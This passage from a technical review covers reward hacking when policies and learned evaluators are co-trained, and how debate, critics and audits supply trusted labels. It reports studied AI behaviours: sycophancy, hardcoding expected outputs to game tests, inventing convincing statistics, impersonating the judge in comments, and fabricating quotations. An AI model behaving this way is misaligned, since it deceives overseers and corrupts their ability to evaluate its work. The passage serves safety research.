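Co-training can fail in ways that training against a frozen evaluator does not. Some of these failures are familiar from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, one network learns to generate images that a second network, the discriminator, will classify as real, while the discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones. GANs are notoriously hard to train because updating either network changes the other's objective.

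Training the policy and evaluator against each other can make them cycle instead of settling, as a small model shows. Let x be how much more often than usual the policy uses some trick, and let y be how much the evaluator overrates that trick. At each step, the policy raises x by 0.1 × y, and the evaluator lowers y by 0.1 × x. They balance only at x = y = 0. From any other starting point, they spiral outward. The policy adopts the trick, the evaluator marks it down, the policy drops it, and the trick's score drifts back up because the evaluator no longer sees any examples. The distance from balance grows by a factor of √1.01 at each step, so after 1,000 steps it is about 145 times as large.

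If the evaluator also trains on stored, labeled examples of the trick, y falls by a further 0.1 × y at each step and the circles shrink. After 100 steps, the distance is around 1% of its starting value. The stored labels stabilize the loop because they correct the evaluator even when the policy isn't using the trick.

Most of the methods store old examples for this reason. Kirchner and colleagues mix solutions from all earlier rounds in equal shares, and Kim and Lee double the weight with each round so that recent solutions count more. Adv-RM keeps every adversarial pair in the data.

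*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker (the "Hacker") to raise the score of a frozen reward model while evading a detector (the "Auditor"). The detector reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates how likely it is that an answer earned its score legitimately. The method stores old attacks that the detector still misses and mixes them into the detector's training data. The attacker trains against a moving average of the detector, in which each update replaces only 0.5%, so it cannot exploit the detector's temporary quirks. After a warm-up period, the detector trains only when the attacker is succeeding.

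Cycling appears as a gold reward that repeatedly rises and falls, or as the return of an exploit that had disappeared. A developer can check for it by having each new evaluator score a fixed collection of earlier exploits.

### Evaluators that reject too much

Training can also make an evaluator reject too many good outputs. Suppose that 1% of a policy's outputs are exploits, and that an evaluator trained on an equal mix of exploits and good outputs rejects 95% of the exploits and 20% of the good outputs. Out of 10,000 outputs, it rejects 95 exploits and 1,980 good outputs. Training the policy against this evaluator then moves the policy away from good outputs that resemble exploits.

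If the evaluator rejects everything, the policy learns nothing. In GRPO, for example, a group of answers that all get the same score produces no update. GANs have the same problem when the discriminator gets too far ahead of the generator. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) describes it in a system that trains a music-writing policy alongside a discriminator. To keep their learning speeds close, the system starts with one discriminator update for every five policy updates. The discriminator trains on recorded data as positive examples and the current policy's music as negative examples. This gives it a reliable signal about which music resembles the data, but music that resembles the data isn't necessarily good.

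When Xu and colleagues added a KL penalty to the pessimistic reward model, the win rate fell from 40.8% to 36.0%, probably because each safeguard excluded some good summaries. If the weight β is too small, the reward model can lower scores that the human comparisons support.

If the evaluator becomes too strict, its scores fall on outputs that trusted labels mark as good. The developer should track how often it accepts a held-out set of good outputs, including unusual ones, because an evaluator that rejects everything would score perfectly on a test containing only attacks.

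### Co-adaptation

In *co-adaptation*, the policy and evaluator converge on bad outputs that the evaluator scores highly. The risk is greatest when one reward trains a single network to play both roles. The average reward is the sum over all outputs y of π(y) × V(y), where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes y and V(y) is the evaluator's score for y. The gradient of this average has two parts, one from changing π and one from changing V.

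Σ V(y) ∇π(y) + Σ π(y) ∇V(y)

The first part makes high-scoring outputs more frequent, and the second raises the scores of outputs that are already frequent. The second part is zero if the evaluator is separate from the policy. When the two share parameters, nothing in the reward favors better work over more lenient scoring.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) measured the effect in a model trained on its own scores without any correction. The model's result on IFEval, a benchmark of how well a model follows explicit instructions, fell by about 19 points over 400 steps. The same could happen when the policy and evaluator share layers, as in the two-headed network described earlier. The developer has to train the evaluator's scores only on labels and prevent the policy's reward from changing them.

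The policy and evaluator can co-adapt even when the training labels are correct. *V1* (2026) trains one model to write code and to judge pairs of its own solutions, with test cases as the ground truth for both tasks. If both solutions in a pair are wrong, the model gets the judging reward by giving both a low score, which is easiest when the solutions are empty or obviously broken. The model may therefore drift toward writing empty solutions, which are useless but which it can judge with perfect accuracy. Leaving out pairs where both solutions are wrong removes this incentive.

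Joint training can lower the evaluator's error rate, as it did in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026). When the evaluator was frozen instead, it made more and more errors as the policy changed, and the policy's results were lower on all five benchmarks.

Co-adaptation is hard to detect from training metrics, because the policy's score rises and the evaluator may look more accurate than ever. Detecting it requires a gold reward based on labels that neither the policy nor the evaluator trains on.

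### Robustness to familiar attacks only

An evaluator may learn to resist only the attacks it trained on. In the best-known example, new attacks have repeatedly broken the defenses that image classifiers gained from adversarial training. Kirchner and colleagues say a decade of work on these defenses has had limited success. The defended Go programs also lost to new adversaries.

Sometimes the evaluator learns to recognize the attacker's style instead of its errors. When Kirchner and colleagues changed the reward so that correctness took priority over convincingness, the sneaky policy did not consistently need more steps to succeed in later rounds. They think the helpful and sneaky roles quickly developed different styles, so the evaluator could tell them apart without learning anything about correctness.

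A different group, Beigi and colleagues, tested Adv-RM. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy under several defenses and measured two exploits: *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy, and gaming code tests, for example by writing the expected outputs into the program.

| Training | Sycophantic answers | Code that games the tests | Code that passes held-out tests |
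|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.1% | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| Ensemble of reward models | 49.8% | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Reward scaled down by the Auditor | 36.4% | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Adv-RM did only a little better than an ensemble. After two rounds, it resisted its own attack, but that attack finds only errors on which two reward models disagree. Beigi and colleagues attribute the remaining sycophancy and test gaming to biases that both reward models learned from the same data.

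Their own method did best, but code gaming still ended at nearly five times its starting rate. The Auditor stays frozen while the final policy trains, on the theory that ordinary training puts less pressure on it than the Hacker did. The results only partly support that theory. Another group should repeat the comparison, because the group that ran it also designed the winning method.

### Testing whether co-training worked

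An evaluator's success against the attacker used in training is weak evidence that it is robust, and so is a policy score that looks better. A more informative test has two parts.

After co-training, the developer freezes the evaluator and trains a new attacker against it, preferably with a different objective. Kirchner and colleagues trained three such attackers. Two earned rewards for wrong solutions that convinced the evaluator, each under a different formula, and the third maximized the evaluator's score. After the first round, none found an exploit within 8,000 steps against evaluators with 1% of the policy's pretraining compute. Against evaluators with 0.1%, two still succeeded until round four.

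The number of steps an attacker needs is more informative than whether it ever succeeds, because the developer can compare it with the length of the planned training run. If the policy will train for 1,000 steps, there is some margin when a dedicated attacker needs 8,000 steps but none when it needs 500.

Testing an evaluator with fixed attacks reveals much less about its robustness than training a policy against it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a stronger model argued for wrong answers to difficult science questions in front of a smaller judge. The judge accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers when the stronger model was simply told to argue for them, and 9.1% when the stronger model was also told that the judge was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defense. The paper warns that results from two fixed strategies do not put an upper limit on how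 often a model that adapts to the judge could succeed.

**Gold reward at equal training length.** The developer trains two policies from the same starting point, one with the co-trained evaluator and one with an ordinary evaluator, and scores both with trusted labels at the same steps. Comparing only the best checkpoints would hide Adv-RM's main benefit, which is that gold reward declines later in training, while comparing only the last checkpoints would exaggerate it, since the developer could have stopped the ordinary run at its peak. Comparing the policies at equal KL divergence from the starting point also shows whether the co-trained evaluator lets the policy change in more useful ways or only makes it change more slowly.

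The ordinary run should also get the simplest protection. Pessimistic training raised the win rate on summaries from 7.2% to 40.8% compared with an unprotected reward model, but by only 0.6 points compared with the same model with a KL penalty. For the same reason, Cooper should be compared with the 57.55% that the checker achieved alone, not with the run that collapsed. If co-training takes three times as much compute, as it did in Adv-RM, the ordinary run should also get the equivalent in extra labels or a larger reward model.

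A better policy can make its evaluator seem more accurate, because good outputs are harder to misjudge than bad ones. Kirchner and colleagues controlled for this by giving the evaluator equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions to each problem and recording how often the solution it rated highest was correct. Evaluators from later rounds did better on this test, which used up to 2,560 solutions per problem. The test, like the rest of the experiment, required knowing which solutions were correct.

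## Getting correct labels when people cannot judge the work unaided

Refreshing and co-training both need trusted labels to correct the evaluator. Most experiments so far used tasks where labels were easy to get, such as Cooper's math problems with known answers. Developers most need a learned evaluator for tasks without known answers. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives open-ended research and summaries of long documents as examples.

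### Two gaps

Let V be the evaluator's score for an output, c the label a person gives it, and Q its true quality. The evaluator's total error is

V − Q = (V − c) + (c − Q).

Refreshing the evaluator brings it closer to the labels but does not narrow the gap between the labels and what people want. That gap appeared in 2017, when a robotic hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball. Simulations with a synthetic gold score leave this gap out.

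The second gap matters most on hard tasks. Suppose labelers approve every correct program and 30% of wrong ones, and the evaluator copies their judgments exactly. If the policy solves 80% of problems, about 7% of the approved programs are wrong. If it solves 20%, about 55% of them are wrong, so most of the reward goes to wrong programs even before the policy learns to exploit the evaluator.

### How people's errors grow under training

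Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured whether training widens the second gap. They trained 7-billion-parameter policies on two tasks. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs. For the questions, they used one reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments and another trained on general chat preferences. The reward for a program was 1 if it passed the problem's two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program.

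They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, giving them three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. The evaluators could run the programs and write their own tests. The last two columns cover only problems that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after training |
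|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. Evaluators took at least as much care with the trained policy's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests. But the trained policy's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while the starting policy's typically failed the first one. The trained policy's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators depended more on testing. When answering questions, the trained policy invented statistics and quotations that people found more convincing than what the starting policy invented.

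Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) cast doubt on the size of these effects in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the code had cut the passages so short that the policy could not have answered 86–88% of the questions, and that the reward models were never given the passages. About a third of the programming problems had also lost their endings. When they reran the setting with the general reward model, gave both models the full text and switched to a newer policy, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of stagnating. When they used the newer policy but kept the old cuts, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it didn't fall as the reward rose. Wen's group replied that the restriction was realistic because judges with little time cannot read long sources either.

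Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study, so the increases in the table may be partly real, but they are still poor estimates of what ordinary RLHF does. The comparison between the runs is more useful. Training on approval improved the work when the policy could find the right answer and the reward model had the evidence for it. When neither was true, it taught the policy almost nothing about correctness. A developer whose labelers cannot check the work is closer to the second case, and often has no missing text to restore.

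*Machine Bullshit* (2025) finds a similar pattern in what a policy writes. It reports that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace benchmark, the same training produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements).

### Four sources of trusted labels

| Source | What it covers | How it fails |
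|---|---|---|
| Formal or executable checks | Proofs, programs with a specification, questions with known answers | Misses any requirement that nobody wrote into the check |
| Delayed real-world outcomes | Work that someone can safely try out | Arrives late and misses effects slower than the trial |
| People helped by critic models | Flaws that a person can confirm once somebody points them out | The critic invents flaws, or misses the same ones as the person |
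| Debate between trained opponents | Disputes that a judge can settle by checking particular claims | The opponents learn to exploit the judge |

The most reliable labels come from a proof checker. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike gives the example of a model that produces a proof or a counterexample for a formal statement, which a program can then verify. The guarantee covers only the statement as written. Tests for ordinary programs are weaker, as the policy trained on two simple tests illustrates, so a developer should hold back some tests that never affect the reward. Even exact labels don't guarantee that learning carries over to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained a policy on known answers to math problems, the gap between its reward on training problems and its reward on new ones was much larger than under an LLM judge.

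Labels based on real-world outcomes are harder for a policy to game than human judgments, but they take time to collect. Leike discusses a hypothetical model that can predict how a drug will affect the body but cannot explain why. Its developers would have to run human trials, which would not detect side effects that appear very slowly. Results that arrive months later are too late for a refresh, but the developer can still use them to measure how often the original labelers were right and decide how far to trust them next time.

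#### People and judges helped by critics

In an early OpenAI experiment, people with a model's critiques noticed 50% more flaws than people without them. Leike called this effect surprisingly strong, because the model wasn't superhuman and the task wasn't hard for people, but he also suggested that the labelers may not have been very careful. Critiques would help less if the labelers were already doing their best.

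Newer evidence, with a weaker model as the judge instead of a person, suggests when critics help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a model answered programming problems and visual logic puzzles, a critic with the same weights said whether it agreed, and the judge labeled the answer right or wrong. For comparison, the judge also labeled answers defended only by the model that wrote them. The study scored the labels with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers.

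The critic improved macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points in three of the five model pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. Where it helped, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many right answers as before. In those three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize its objections instead of checking them. Further rounds of argument after the first critique added no measurable benefit.

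Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and the three that benefited were also the most capable. Still, a critic as strong as the policy can help a judge that is weaker than both. If the evaluator already recognizes bad work as well as the critic does, the critique gives it little new information. A developer can check whether a critic would add anything before training by comparing how well the critic and the evaluator classify a few hundred answers of known quality.

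#### Debate

In debate, two models argue for opposite conclusions in front of a judge, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with human judges, using 100 pairs of true and false statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person chose the statement they thought was true, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single copy argued for one side and answered questions, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

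The starting figure is below 50% partly because about half the participants began with a false belief about the topic, so debate did correct some misconceptions. But 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two choices, and if a developer used these judgments as labels, 42% of the labels would be wrong. Weighted voting among several people was more accurate, at 65.3%. Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from about 85% to 79%, though the fall was not statistically significant.

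Unlike Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues trained their debaters, in an experiment close to the equal-capability case. The judge, a frozen smaller model, solved about 67% of new math problems by itself, and the policy started slightly below that level. The same policy learned to play both the solver, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which argued that the solution was wrong. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The solver's reward was the share r of votes that accepted its answer, and the critic's was 1 − r. Kenton and colleagues used known answers only to measure accuracy, not for training.

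Without a critic, the policy soon surpassed the judge and learned to exploit it, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a policy trained on the known answers. More importantly, accuracy with the critic then stayed near its peak. A developer without correct labels cannot tell when to stop training, so this tolerance for overtraining makes the critic more useful than the two-point gain in peak accuracy suggests.

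These gains depended on limiting each critique to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won almost every exchange, because the judge favored length. Against a deliberately weakened judge, the critic also made up quotations from the solution. Letting the solver rebut the critique made that judge more reliable, although the rebuttals contained many capital letters and accusations. Concurrent work by another group with a similar setup found that critics exploited the judge with spurious objections.

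In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained the critic on known answers. It learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the correct verdict. Debate can therefore reveal what the policy knows only to the extent that the judge can follow the debate. All of this evidence comes from problems with one right answer, and the researchers expect it to be harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive argument when there is no such answer.

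### When nobody can present the flaw

Critics and debaters both have to find a flaw and show it to the judge, and sometimes they can't. On some tasks, a dishonest debater can make a false claim that an honest opponent has no practical way to refute, which is called the *obfuscated arguments* problem.

The standard example is a debater who claims that a very large number is prime. If the number is the product of two large primes, either one would refute the claim, but finding them could take an impractical amount of computing. Fast statistical tests can reveal that a number is not prime without finding a divisor, so the honest opponent may know that the claim is false and still lose if the judge wants to see a divisor.

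Leike answers that the judge can learn how a primality test works and accept its result as evidence. One simple test uses the fact that if p is prime and a is not a multiple of p, then dividing a^(p−1) by p leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64, which shows that 91 is not prime without finding its divisors, 7 and 13. A model with a reliable "intuition" is a harder case if it can offer no evidence for it.

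In that case, Leike proposes discarding the work. If a program relies on a claim that some number is prime, the assistant can point out that the claim lacks evidence, and the developer rejects the program whether the claim came from a good intuition or an attempt to plant a bug. Suppose 600 of 1,000 programs are sound, 400 of the sound ones come with evidence that a reviewer can check, and the reviewer mistakenly accepts 10 unsound ones. Rejecting the rest leaves 410 programs, 98% of them sound, but discards 200 sound ones. The developer then has to use slower code that someone can verify, or ask people to do the task. Leike thinks this burden could be substantial but perhaps bearable for alignment research, and he did not know how often the problem would arise in practice.

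His rule becomes harder to apply during training, because a policy rewarded for evidence learns to produce whatever evaluators accept as evidence. In the study by Wen and colleagues, human evaluators accepted invented statistics. The rule is therefore safe only when the assistant verifies the evidence, for instance by repeating the calculation. It also discourages correct work that is hard to explain, which is another form of the legibility tax.

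A related approach is to ask the judge a smaller question. When an answer is too difficult for evaluators to assess as a whole, *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) has judges decide only whether one specific, falsifiable claim about it is true. Someone who cannot review a code base may still be able to confirm that it crashes on an empty file. The paper argues that this makes judges less susceptible to style. The method does not help with flaws that no critic has stated as a claim.

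FAR.AI objects to recursive reward modeling because some outputs fool both the person and the assistant. This objection applies to every form of assistance. Suppose a person alone would approve 30% of wrong outputs, and the assistant fails to flag 20% of them. If their errors are independent, only 6% get past both. But those 6% are now the only wrong outputs that earn a reward, so training makes them more common. Assistance slows this process by making exploits rarer at the start, but it helps less if the assistant is a copy of the policy and shares its errors.

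### Checks that work without a gold score

A developer can spot some exploits without knowing which outputs are correct. In the runs without a critic, Kenton and colleagues saw the solver insert comments that impersonated the judge. By 30% of the way through training, these comments appeared in about 90% of its outputs. The judge's written replies also shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Chandna and colleagues became suspicious when their trained policies gave the same letter as the answer to about 98% of two-choice questions. Tracking repeated phrases, answer frequencies and the length of the judge's replies takes almost no effort, but it reveals only crude exploits.

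A developer can estimate how many errors reviewers miss by planting errors and measuring how many they catch. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and find 30 of the policy's own, the developer can estimate that the policy made about 43. Leike recommends making targeted changes that make a response better or worse, then measuring how well people tell the two versions apart with different kinds of assistance. The developer should also submit good work unchanged, because critics sometimes report problems that don't exist.

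This estimate assumes that the policy's errors are as easy to notice as the planted ones, and training can make this false. Wen and colleagues found that people caught about 70% of the starting policy's wrong programs but only 52% of the trained policy's. With 52% detection, the same 30 discoveries would mean about 58 errors. Wen and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations. In earlier work, this kind of probe had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the policies trained with ordinary RLHF. Developers should therefore include confirmed mistakes from the current policy among the planted errors and update them as the policy changes.

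A second evaluator that the policy never trains against can also help reveal exploitation. If the training evaluator's scores keep rising while the second one's level off or fall, the policy may be exploiting the first. The outputs on which the two disagree most are worth checking first, since Bukharin and colleagues found that disagreement was almost unrelated to quality on ordinary outputs. As with ensembles, this check misses any error that both evaluators share.

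Asking several judges to discuss their verdicts can hide their disagreement. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three to seven model judges and found no significant gain in accuracy, even with more judges. In panels of similar judges, correct minorities gave up their view more often than mistaken minorities corrected theirs. The pattern reversed in diverse panels. A developer should record each judge's verdict before any discussion, because a judge who dissents correctly may switch to the wrong verdict.

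An audit of the highest-scoring outputs directly examines what training is reinforcing. The auditors should have far more time than the usual labelers. In the reading task used by Wen and colleagues, the evaluators had three minutes, while the correct answers came from three to five readers with no time limit. Comparing slow and quick labels for the same outputs measures the part of the second gap that comes from haste. A refresh with quick labels would not reveal that part.

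If auditors examine 60 randomly chosen top-scoring outputs and find no serious flaw, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of such outputs have one. This assumes they notice every flaw. If planted errors show that they notice only half, the limit rises to about 10%. Neither figure covers flaws that experts would miss even with plenty of time, or flaws in outputs that score too low to be sampled. Wen and colleagues warn that developers can be misled too, so a few reassuring examples are weak evidence.

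A developer who acts on these checks also weakens them. FAR.AI notes that even a tool that supplies no reward comes under some optimization pressure if developers use its results to decide whether to abort a run or change its settings. Training ten versions of a policy and keeping the one with the cleanest audit is best-of-10 sampling with the auditors as the evaluator. At least one group of auditors, with its own planted errors, should therefore see nothing until the developer has chosen the final policy.
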